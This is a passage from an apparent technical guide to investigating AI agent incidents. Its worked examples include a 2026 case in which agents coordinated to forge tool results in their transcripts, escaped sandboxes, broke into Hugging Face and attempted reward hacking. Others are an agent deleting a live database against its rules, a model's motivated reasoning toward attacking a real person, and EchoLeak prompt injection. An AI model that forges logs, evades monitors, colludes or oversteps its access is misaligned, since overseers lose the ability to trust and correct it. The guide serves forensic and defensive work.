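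With 93 successes in a sample of 100, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. This fits the investigators' estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. They also believe that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. The text's figure of 99 out of 100 gives an interval from about 94.6% to almost 100%, so the claim is likely, but the sample alone doesn't quite establish it.

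These figures measure coverage of messages, not of agents. An agent that posted 500 messages was 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that posted a single message, so the set could lack a fair number of agents that posted little and still score well. The test also can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found some communication in other places, including on outside services, though their searches suggest it was a small minority.

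The board could have been incomplete. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the servers that held it. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They also had no transcripts from the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. They consider serious alteration unlikely but can't rule it out.

The names on the messages weren't fully reliable either. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another, and agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key wrote a message, but not which agent held the key, because any agent could post a new key under any name. To identify a writer with confidence, the investigators had to find the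 message in a transcript.

### False entries in the transcripts

The agents had a reason to falsify their records. They had worked out how to produce the answers to their hacking tasks without doing the hacking. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without falsifying their records.

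Agents worked on the problem together for several days. At first they could only add false text to the result of a command. By 11 July they could suppress the real result, and later that day they could make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, an agent issued a command that should have created a file and printed a particular result. The transcript showed a false result, and the file did not exist. An investigator who looked for the file would have had reason to doubt the transcript.

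Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the set. All the cases they found were small and easy to spot, such as a command to print "REAL" that returned "SPOOFTEST". The number is a minimum because the AI classifier that searched for false results missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

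After some preparation, the method gave an agent a flexible way to disguise what it was doing, but two limits made it harder to hide something serious. The agent had to prepare the deception with actions that appeared in its transcript, so there should be signs of the preparation even if the later entries are false. The method also did not let the agent see results that were missing from the transcript.

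The investigators looked for larger or subtler falsification and found none. They argue that crude tests are far from a deception that leaves no trace, so if agents had progressed from one to the other, they would expect to see some attempts of middling quality. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the classifier recognising middling attempts, and it missed some crude ones. The investigators therefore found no sign of a large deception, but their search could have overlooked one.

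Many agents also edited or deleted existing log files on their own machines, but OpenAI's transcripts did not come from those files. Others tried to trigger a container reset, which would have erased recent history. The investigators found no case where this worked up to 13 July. They can't rule out that it worked later, because agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems after that date.

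OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the false results that Wijk and colleagues report in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's statement appears in a passage about how the models had learned to cheat, so it may concern a different set of runs. OpenAI may also mean that no agent altered a log after the system had written it, or its monitors may use a separate record. Any of these readings would remove the contradiction, but neither report makes clear which is correct. The answer matters because OpenAI now relies on monitors that read tool calls. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the 96 transcripts with what its monitors received.

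### Logs that expose tampering

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every entry from 501 onwards.

An intruder who controls the whole log can rewrite entries and recompute the hashes to match. The logging system should therefore send its latest hash to separate storage at regular intervals. If it does so every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most about a minute of history without leaving a mismatch.

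Checking a single entry in a long hash chain can take a lot of data. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it. An investigator can then verify one entry using only the hashes along its branch. They report that this cuts the proof from about 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

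A hash chain would have revealed an agent's edit to an old entry, but not the false results in the 96 transcripts, because those were already false when the system first recorded them. Detecting false results like these requires a second record of the same event, made somewhere else. For example, a deployer could record the command the model requested, the program the machine ran, and what the receiving system did, then compare the three automatically.

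The second recorder has to be well out of the agent's reach. On 9 July two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that surrounded their sandbox, according to OpenAI, and ten days later agents took over a physical or virtual server beneath a container. A recorder on either machine would have been at risk. Sending each entry to another system immediately is safer. An agent that takes over the machine can stop or falsify later entries, but it can't remove the ones that show how it took over. Numbering the entries and sending a regular signal when nothing is happening would also make a gap obvious.

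### Chain of thought as evidence

An agent's chain of thought is often the quickest way to find out what it was trying to do. OpenAI describes its models as "highly explicit" when reasoning about attempts to deceive the graders. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents planning to falsify their chains of thought and found none, even among those working hard to falsify their actions. They suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so training has given the models little reason to disguise it.

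The reasoning can still be mistaken about events. The agent that started the message board wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when in fact the others had found its board. Its chain of thought is good evidence of how it understood the situation, but the board's records are better evidence of what happened.

Inferring a motive is also harder than finding a plan. The investigators had an AI agent label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as wanting a solution to their task or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully and think the two motives were often hard to separate. Their broad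 conclusion that most agents wanted to learn how to fool the scorer is plausible, but the percentages are rough.

More fundamentally, a model's stated reasoning may omit what influenced it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Models sometimes switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

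Given these results, an agent's failure to mention an influence is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a sentence in a web page caused an agent to misbehave. If agents mention such an influence 25% of the time when it is real and never when it isn't, finding no mention lowers the probability only to 43%. A clear mention would be far more informative. The 25% comes from older models answering exam questions, so an investigator shouldn't apply it directly to a modern agent, but a mention is still likely to be stronger evidence than the lack of one.

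Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They point out that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but if a task is so hard that the model has to reason in text, the text should reveal much more. When they made harmful tasks this difficult, models needed a lot of help to hide what they were doing from a monitor.

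Both findings can be true. Together they suggest that the chain of thought is probably better evidence of how an agent did something than of what first led it to try. Breaking into a company's servers takes many dependent steps, and an agent that plans them in text will usually leave a usable account of the plan. Its first departure from its instructions may leave no such account, because a phrase in a document or a habit from training could cause it without the model needing to write anything about it. The repair usually depends on what caused that first departure.

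### Asking the agent afterwards

An agent's later explanation of an action is weaker evidence than its reasoning at the time. The model produces that explanation from whatever is in its context window, and it may have no access to the process that led to the action.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of a model wrongly describing how it reached an answer. They examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it used parallel processes, one estimating the rough size of the total and another working out the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the one.

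Gaps in an agent's context make the problem worse. After a container reset returned one of OpenAI's agents to an earlier state, the agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. If an investigator had asked whether it had posted them, it might have said no without intending to deceive.

An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead if it contains something an investigator can check. "The refund policy I retrieved allowed it" points to a document the investigator can open, while "I thought the customer wanted a refund" is hard to test. If investigators ask several saved copies of the session the same question, matching answers aren't strong confirmation, because copies of one model are likely to produce the same plausible but false explanation.

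### How far to trust AI analysts

Hardly anyone could investigate an incident as large as July's without AI. Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from its own log. Using AI saves a lot of time, but there is a large risk that an analyst's mistake will become part of the official account.

The analysts in the METR and Redwood study made many errors. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and they expect that other errors remain.

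Errors of judgement may be harder to catch than missing data. As an analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

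GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that it had lied in its analysis, and they worried that reading about agents helping each other might make it more inclined to help them too. They saw no specific case of this. Using a different developer's model for at least some of the work would still be a sensible precaution, but it would not remove the problem, because models from different developers can share blind spots.

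Benchmarks give a rough idea of how well models can find the source of a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than guessing.

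Training helps models identify the step that caused a run to fail. *AgenTracer* (2025) built training examples by replaying failed runs with corrections and by inserting faults into successful ones, so that this step was known in advance. A small model trained on these examples beat much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18%.

Both papers tested models released in 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score considerably higher. The scores also depend on each failure having one decisive step. In July, one agent started the message board, another found the Hugging Face credentials, and a third was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. An analyst that had to name a single culprit could reasonably choose any of the three, or the people who connected all the agents to one service.

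Investigators can measure their own analysts' reliability instead of relying on a benchmark. They can insert false entries into copies of ordinary transcripts and count how many the analyst finds. They should also check a random sample of the transcripts the analyst cleared. In the July case, the classifier left about 1,200 transcripts unflagged. If experts thoroughly checked a random 60 of these and found no false results, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rest contained any. Nearly 60 cases could still have been missed, on top of the 96 already found. The experts would also need machine records from outside the transcripts to be sure of the 60 they had checked.

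## Telling prompt injection, misgeneralised goals and tool error apart

Even a good timeline doesn't establish why an agent acted. If an agent emails a customer file to a stranger, an outsider may have planted an instruction in something the agent read, training may have given the agent an aim that nobody wanted, or the mail tool may have filled in the wrong address. Each cause needs a different repair, so the problem can recur if investigators retrain the model when the address book was wrong, or correct the address book when someone had planted an instruction.

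### What each cause looks like in the record

Prompt injection makes an agent follow text from someone other than its user or operator. If it caused the damage, the harmful aim should appear first in something the agent read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's description. Signs of that aim should appear in the agent's reasoning or tool calls only after it has read that text. If an attacker wrote the text, the harmful act will usually benefit the attacker, and other agents that read the same text may do the same thing.

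EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented example. Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison (2025). SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated it critical. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* quotes Microsoft as finding no real attack that had used it. The researchers knew what had caused the leak because they had set it up themselves.

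Investigators of a real leak have to find the planted text and then show that it changed what the agent did, because agents often read such text and ignore it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and ran current models on them. Twelve of the rebuilt cases were published injection attacks on real products, including EchoLeak. The planted text reached the model in 108 of 166 logged sessions, but only 2 of 180 sessions ended in harm.

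A tool error occurs when a fault in a tool, its description, its permissions or the scaffold turns a reasonable decision into damage. Investigators can test for one by asking whether the agent's decision would have been sensible if everything in its context about its tools had been true. If so, the fault probably lies outside the model. Tool errors usually leave a mismatch between the call in the transcript and the effect in the receiving system's log, or between a tool's description and its behaviour. A permissions fault leaves no such mismatch, because the tool does what the agent asked, but on a system the agent should not have been able to reach. Investigators can find it by comparing the agent's access with what its job required.

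A misgeneralised goal is an aim learned in training that worked on the training tasks but leads to unwanted actions in a new situation. The aim appears in the agent's reasoning or actions, but has no source in its instructions or in anything it read. The tools work as described, and the agent pursues the aim competently. The agent should also behave similarly in other runs, with different users and documents.

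A misgeneralised goal is the hardest of the three to establish because investigators have to infer it from the agent's behaviour, whereas they can find direct evidence of a planted instruction or a broken tool.

### Where the idea of a misgeneralised goal comes from

The first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely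 to go for it.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path through the game, written τ. Either something with a goal produced the path, or a fixed rule with no goal did. For each explanation they average over the possible goals or rules, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. A goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate goal R:

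P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

An agent is more likely to have been pursuing a particular goal if that goal was plausible to begin with and makes the observed path likely. Several goals may meet these criteria about equally well. In CoinRun, the agent could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, and the researchers needed more experiments to show that "move right" described its goal better. One run of a commercial agent will usually leave at least as much doubt about its goal.

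In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond agents trained by reward. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation, by which they mean that a little tuning or a better prompt would get it to do so. Otherwise, it is a capability failure.

In one experiment, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a guide that always went the wrong way, the agent followed that guide too and kept collecting penalties, although it could see them. This was goal misgeneralisation. When they instead turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck in one place, which was a capability failure.

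"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" describes a misgeneralised goal in the language model Gopher. The prompt gave Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It could do arithmetic, but it had learned from the examples to ask at least one question first.

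In all of these cases the designers had rewarded or demonstrated the right thing. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a flawed specification, where the designers' scoring rewards the wrong thing, as in reward hacking. An investigator of a commercial agent can rarely make this distinction, because it depends on what the developer rewarded in training. The developer's records might settle it. Without them, the investigator can often conclude only that the problem came from training.

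Even the line between goals and capabilities is less clear in practice than in a game. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal may cause an agent to perform badly, and that researchers could not yet show conclusively that a system had learned such a goal.

### What counts as evidence of it now

The best recent attempt to tell these causes apart comes from AISI's investigation of its own July 2026 incident. In the worst run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack software maintained by a real person unconnected to the test, and described the people involved as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake.

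They resumed the run in a simulation and added facts to the model's context suggesting that the maintainer was real. When they asked Mythos 5 separately, about four such facts were enough to make it more likely than not to answer that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With sixteen, it still continued the attack in every run they observed. This is close to the condition that Shah and colleagues set, because the model could make the right judgement but didn't act on it while working on the task.

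Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the model made about whether the maintainer was real. Every one favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. A merely confused model should sometimes have made bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. The investigators call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task.

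Finally, the behaviour recurred. Across 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

This evidence makes a simple mistake unlikely, but it is weaker on where the aim came from. Järviniemi and colleagues had no information about how Anthropic trained the model and call their evidence on that point "relatively indirect". The low rates are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's newer models often recognised the scenarios as tests of their conduct and may have behaved better as a result. An investigator with one transcript and no access to the developer has much less evidence, and should report a misgeneralised goal as a hypothesis.

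### Other explanations to exclude

An ambiguous instruction can produce behaviour that looks sinister. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, collects ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down. Their instructions conflicted, and they stopped disabling it when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had apparently taken the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore.

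An ambiguous request doesn't always rule out a fault in the model. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet listing both readings of a request in a game and then choosing the one that suited it better. An investigator who finds an ambiguous request should check whether the agent noticed the ambiguity. If it did, and could have asked the user, the wording only partly explains the incident.

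Investigators can also be too quick to accept confusion as the explanation. A researcher who worked on *Why did my model do that?* later wrote that confusion about the user's intent fitted all the team's evidence on OpenAI's o3, but called this "far from conclusive".

In a misuse case, the user's own request has a harmful aim, and the agent does what the user wanted. The investigator should look at earlier conversations, since a user can spread a request over several of them. The investigator should also check whether the user wrote the text, because someone who pastes in a web page and asks the agent to follow it may have passed on an attacker's instruction without reading it.

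In a capability failure, the agent has the right aim but carries it out badly. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to request $30 from someone and an agent that proposes a tool for sending money. The payment tool would work correctly, so this is not a tool error unless the tool's description was misleading. The paper distinguishes choosing the wrong tool from giving the right tool the wrong details. Both can look like a tool error to someone who sees only the payment.

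If the receiving service logged an action that isn't in the agent's transcript, someone may have used stolen credentials, or the transcript may be incomplete. Theft is the more likely explanation if the request came from an unfamiliar network address or at a time when the agent wasn't running.

Investigators should also confirm that an agent was responsible. Wang and colleagues found that an AI agent had been blamed in a headline for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, apparently the case that Tom's Hardware reported. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

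### Five questions to ask of the record

The table gives the answers an investigator should usually expect under each explanation. None of them is decisive alone.

| Explanation | Where does the harmful aim first appear? | Did the agent know the act was out of bounds? | Did the tool do what the agent asked? | Did the act serve a third party? | Does it recur elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | In material the agent read | Possibly | Yes | Usually the writer of the text | Among agents that read the same text |
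| Misgeneralised goal | In the agent's own reasoning or actions | Often, at least when asked separately | Yes | Only by chance | In the same model, across different tasks |
| Tool error | Nowhere; only the effect is harmful | No | No, unless the fault was in its permissions or description | Only by chance | Wherever the tool is in use, even with another model |
| Ambiguous instruction | In one reading of the request | Usually not | Yes | Rarely | Until someone rewords the request |
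| Misuse by the user | In the user's request | Possibly | Yes | The user, or someone the user chose | In the same user's other sessions |
| Capability failure | Nowhere, or in a mistaken step | No | Yes | Only by chance | On similar or harder tasks |
| Stolen credentials | Outside the transcript | The agent took no part | It did what the thief asked | The thief | Wherever the credentials work |

The most useful question is where the text first appeared, but answering it requires a complete record, including the history of the agent's memory. Investigators should trace the text back to its author.

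Sometimes the agent itself wrote the injected prompt. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an OpenAI report from September 2026 on "self-generated prompt injections" in compaction summaries. An investigator who has only the summary might look for an attacker who doesn't exist.

The text that misleads an agent may also come from an outsider who meant no harm. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, returned to the first harmful step in each, and changed one thing at a time. Removing an attacker's text at least halved the rate of harm in 13 sessions, and removing an innocent third party's text did so in 21. An old manual that recommends deleting a folder can mislead an agent as effectively as a planted instruction. Both count as prompt injection if the agent follows the text instead of its user, but the investigator should record whether anyone planted the text,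 because only an attacker is likely to try again.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines misalignment as knowingly acting against the user's intent, and a mistake as causing harm without realising it. An explicit statement in the agent's reasoning is better evidence than silence of what the agent knew. In 164 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them it had already read a tool result that showed it.

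A third party can benefit by accident, for example by receiving a misdirected payment. The investigator should ask whether the recipient could have influenced the agent, perhaps by writing something it read.

When using recurrence to find a cause, an investigator should vary the model and the situation separately. If different companies' models all make the same mistake in one situation, the cause is probably in the situation. If one model does similar things in many situations and others don't, the cause is more likely to be its training. Wang and colleagues found that differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models only 2%. Järviniemi and colleagues found large differences between models in the same set of hacking scenarios. These results are compatible because most of Wang and colleagues' incidents were ordinary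 accidents or attacks, while AISI's scenarios tested how far a model would go to finish a difficult task.

### How common each cause is

Investigators also need some idea of which causes are likely before they look at the evidence. Wang and colleagues collected public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 that they had checked and that met their criteria. The pattern depends heavily on where a report came from:

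| Source of the report | Incidents | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to real users or organisations | 72 | 2 |
| Attacks that researchers demonstrated on products | 89 | 76 |

The remaining 38 came from developers' own tests and from reports on attack campaigns. Of the 72 cases of real harm, 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and having the authority to take drastic action without a check (21). In another 10, the agent exceeded its task. Only those 10 look much like misgeneralised goals, and some may have other explanations.

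Someone who had read mainly security research would greatly overestimate how often prompt injection is the cause. But the figure of 2 in 72 is probably too low for data leaks, because the cases all come from public reports. People notice a deleted database, while an attacker who steals data has good reason to hide it. The labels are also uncertain, since AI models assigned them. When another model relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels, it agreed on the cause in only 55.

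### A worked example

Suppose an agent has emailed a customer file to someone outside the company. The figures that follow are invented. Before examining the transcript, the investigator assigns a probability of 0.2 to prompt injection, 0.2 to a misgeneralised goal and 0.6 to tool error. The investigator puts injection well above 2 in 72 because this incident is a leak rather than a deletion.

The investigator then finds that the outsider's address first appears in a document the agent retrieved. The next step is to estimate how likely this finding would be under each cause. Under injection it is very likely, at 0.9, because the attacker has to supply an address somehow. A model pursuing an aim of its own would seldom take the address from a retrieved document, so the figure is 0.1. For tool error it is 0.2, since a faulty search could have returned the wrong customer's record. Multiplying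 each starting probability by its likelihood, and dividing by the total of 0.32, gives the new probabilities:

| Cause | Before | Likelihood of the finding | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Misgeneralised goal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Tool error | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Injection is now the leading explanation, but only slightly more likely than not, so announcing an attack would be premature. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If the investigator had started with 0.03 for injection and divided the rest between the other causes in the same proportion as before, the finding would have raised injection to only about 0.14.

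The next evidence should separate injection from tool error, which now share 94% of the probability. The mail server's log is quick to check. If the agent asked to send the file to a colleague and the server sent it to the outsider, the mail tool or the scaffold changed the address, and the investigation is nearly finished. If the agent asked to send it to the outsider, that finding might have a likelihood of 0.95 under injection or a misgeneralised goal and 0.3 under tool error, because the search tool could still be at fault. The probability of injection then rises to 0.76, tool error falls to 0.16, and a misgeneralised goal is at 0.08.

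The investigator should then read the passage around the address. It may be an instruction to send customer files there, or only a supplier's contact details. These are the likelihoods and the results:

| Cause | Likelihood of an instruction | Probability if it is an instruction | Likelihood of contact details | Probability if it is contact details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
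| Misgeneralised goal | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Tool error | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Reading one paragraph could therefore make injection almost certain or make tool error the leading explanation again. An investigator would read it first, since that takes a minute. If the paragraph contains an instruction, the investigator would ask who added the document, when, and whether other agents have retrieved it. If it contains only contact details, the search tool's log should show why the tool returned that document.

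The calculation is useful mainly because it makes the investigator write down what each cause predicts before looking at the evidence. But its probabilities add up to one across only three causes, so it can't identify a cause that was left off the list. For example, if the passage contains only contact details, the agent may have picked the wrong recipient from a page full of addresses, which is a capability failure. A real calculation should include that possibility and the other rival explanations.

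The calculation also treats the causes as mutually exclusive. That assumption is reasonable for a narrow question, such as how the address got into the email, but it works poorly for explaining the whole incident, because causes can combine. For example, an injection may succeed only where a tool has too much access.

### Contributing factors

Ezell and colleagues avoid that problem by tracing an agent incident to a chain of causes. They borrow this approach from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators look at the organisation and the working conditions as well as the pilot's mistake. Their framework has three kinds of factor.

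System factors stay the same each time the agent is used. They include its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffold. Contextual factors vary with the situation and include the task, the tools and the available information. For example, a support agent may give generic advice because a request limit stopped it from looking up a customer's orders.

Cognitive errors are the failures closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They illustrate each with an agent adding payments to a website, which might overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscriptions need repeated billing, choose a riskier way to collect card details, or leave out error handling. They use these categories to describe visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks as a person does.

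In the framework, a prompt injection and a faulty tool are both contextual factors, though a fault in the scaffold is a system factor. A misgeneralised goal begins as a system factor, in training, and shows up as an error in decision-making.

EchoLeak involved all three kinds of factor. The system factor was that Copilot's scaffold failed to filter the malicious email or block the harmful output. The email was the contextual factor, and the model made a cognitive error by following the instructions hidden in it. Willison adds that Copilot, like many products with similar flaws, combined access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send data out.

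Removing any of these might have stopped the leak. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attack, none of the models they tested carried it out, and Claude Haiku 4.5 described the planted requests as attacks and refused them. This suggests that a better model can avoid the cognitive error even when the malicious email is present. The filter is still needed, because other planted text may work.

Asking for "the root cause" is therefore often a mistake. If any one of four changes would have prevented the harm, calling one of them the root cause is partly a choice, and people may choose the one that is easiest to fix or that somebody else is responsible for. Experiments on 208 harmful sessions suggest that having several causes is common. Wang and colleagues found at least one cause in 118 of them, and in 62 sessions two or more separate changes each at least halved the rate of harm.

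In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database with no attacker involved. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had a standing rule against making changes, a task that seemed to need one, and credentials for the live database, which was also used for development. The agent disobeyed the rule, but the shared database also contributed, and the company could fix that without waiting for a better model.

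OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in also lists several factors. OpenAI gives separate lessons for security and alignment. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it names four patterns in the models' behaviour that "contributed", including reward hacking and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.

Official forms differ in how they record the cause of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission's template has the reporter give a "likely cause" early on and the definitive root cause in the final report. The OECD's framework lets the reporter say whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, a question that is easier to answer honestly in the first days.

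A list of factors can become a way of blaming everything and fixing nothing. One safeguard is to include a factor only if the harm would have been less likely or smaller without it. Another is to name someone who can change it. If the passage in the worked example turned out to be a planted instruction, the list might look like this:

| Contributing factor | Kind | Who can change it | Evidence that would support it |
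|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold passed text from documents to the model without marking it as untrusted | System | The team that maintains the scaffold | The exact request sent to the model |
| Outsiders could add documents to the collection | Contextual | The owner of the document store | The document's upload record |
| The mail tool could send customer files to any address | Contextual | The administrator of the mail system | The tool's permissions on that day |
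| The agent treated a sentence in a document as a request from its user | Cognitive | The model's developer | The agent's reasoning, if it mentions the sentence |

The company can deal with the first three factors itself. Restricting the mail tool would also limit the damage from a misgeneralised goal or a capability failure, so the company could reasonably do that on the first day, while it is still only 56% sure of an injection. The fourth factor is the hardest to confirm from records alone, because the agent may never have mentioned the sentence. The company would have to run the agent again with that sentence removed.

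## Testing a suspected cause by experiment

Investigators can test a suspected cause by rerunning the agent from a saved state, first unchanged and then with one thing altered. For example, if a company suspects that a sentence in a document led its agent to email a customer file to an outsider, it would remove only that sentence and compare how often the agent sends the file. If the agent sends the file in 40 of 100 unchanged runs and 2 of 100 altered ones, the sentence almost certainly contributed.

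### Setting up a rerun

To restore the state, investigators need at least the transcript and snapshots of the file system, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. They also need working tools, but the agent must not email real people, so they replace the mail server with a stand-in that records each request and returns a realistic reply. Playing back the old results isn't enough, because a new run soon makes calls that the original never made. The essay suggests having a language model simulate the results of outside services that nobody can restore. A simulated result could change the agent's behaviour, so the unchanged and altered runs should use the same stand-ins.

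Investigators should restart the agent from a point before it first read the suspect text. If they go back only one step, the context window may already contain a plan to send the file. Deleting the text from the document would leave that plan in place, so the text would seem to have no effect even if it led to the plan.

When a run has many steps, investigators may not know which one mattered. They can restart the run several times from its midpoint and count how often the harm follows. If it nearly always follows, the decisive step came before the midpoint, and if it rarely does, the step came after. Provided that a single step raised the risk sharply, repeating this on the remaining half narrows 64 steps to a single step after six rounds.

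A late restart also saves money, because a fault that affects one conversation in 500 may recur in most reruns of the conversation where it happened. But the rate in those reruns measures only how often that situation leads to harm, so it can't be used to estimate how often customers will encounter the situation.

### What each result suggests

Most changes can make the harm rarer for more than one reason:

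| Change | Cause it supports if the harm becomes rarer | Another cause that predicts the same result | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspect sentence | Prompt injection | Capability failure, if the edit also removed an address the agent had picked by mistake | Leave the address in the document |
| Repair the tool | Tool error | Any cause, if the repaired tool now blocks the act | Count what the agent requests as well as what happens |
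| Clarify the instruction | Ambiguous instruction | A misgeneralised goal that a firm instruction can override | Ask the model separately what the original instruction meant |
| Make the task solvable | Reward hacking | Unclear instructions about what to do when stuck | Keep the task impossible, but tell the agent it may report failure |
| Use a different model | Something in the first model's training | Capability failure in the first model | Give the first model easier versions of the task |

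Asking the model what an instruction meant works best when it isn't judging its own conduct. In one experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. According to a reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?*, when researchers continued the run and asked the model whether this was legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time. When they described the same act in the third person, it never said yes, so the instructions were evidently clear enough for the model to apply them to someone else.

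Two further sets of runs would give stronger evidence that the planted sentence caused the leak. The company could replace it with a harmless sentence of the same length, to check that the agent wasn't reacting to the edit itself. It could also add the planted sentence to a document that never contained it. If the agent then starts sending out files, the sentence can cause a leak in more than one setting.

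### When several causes combine

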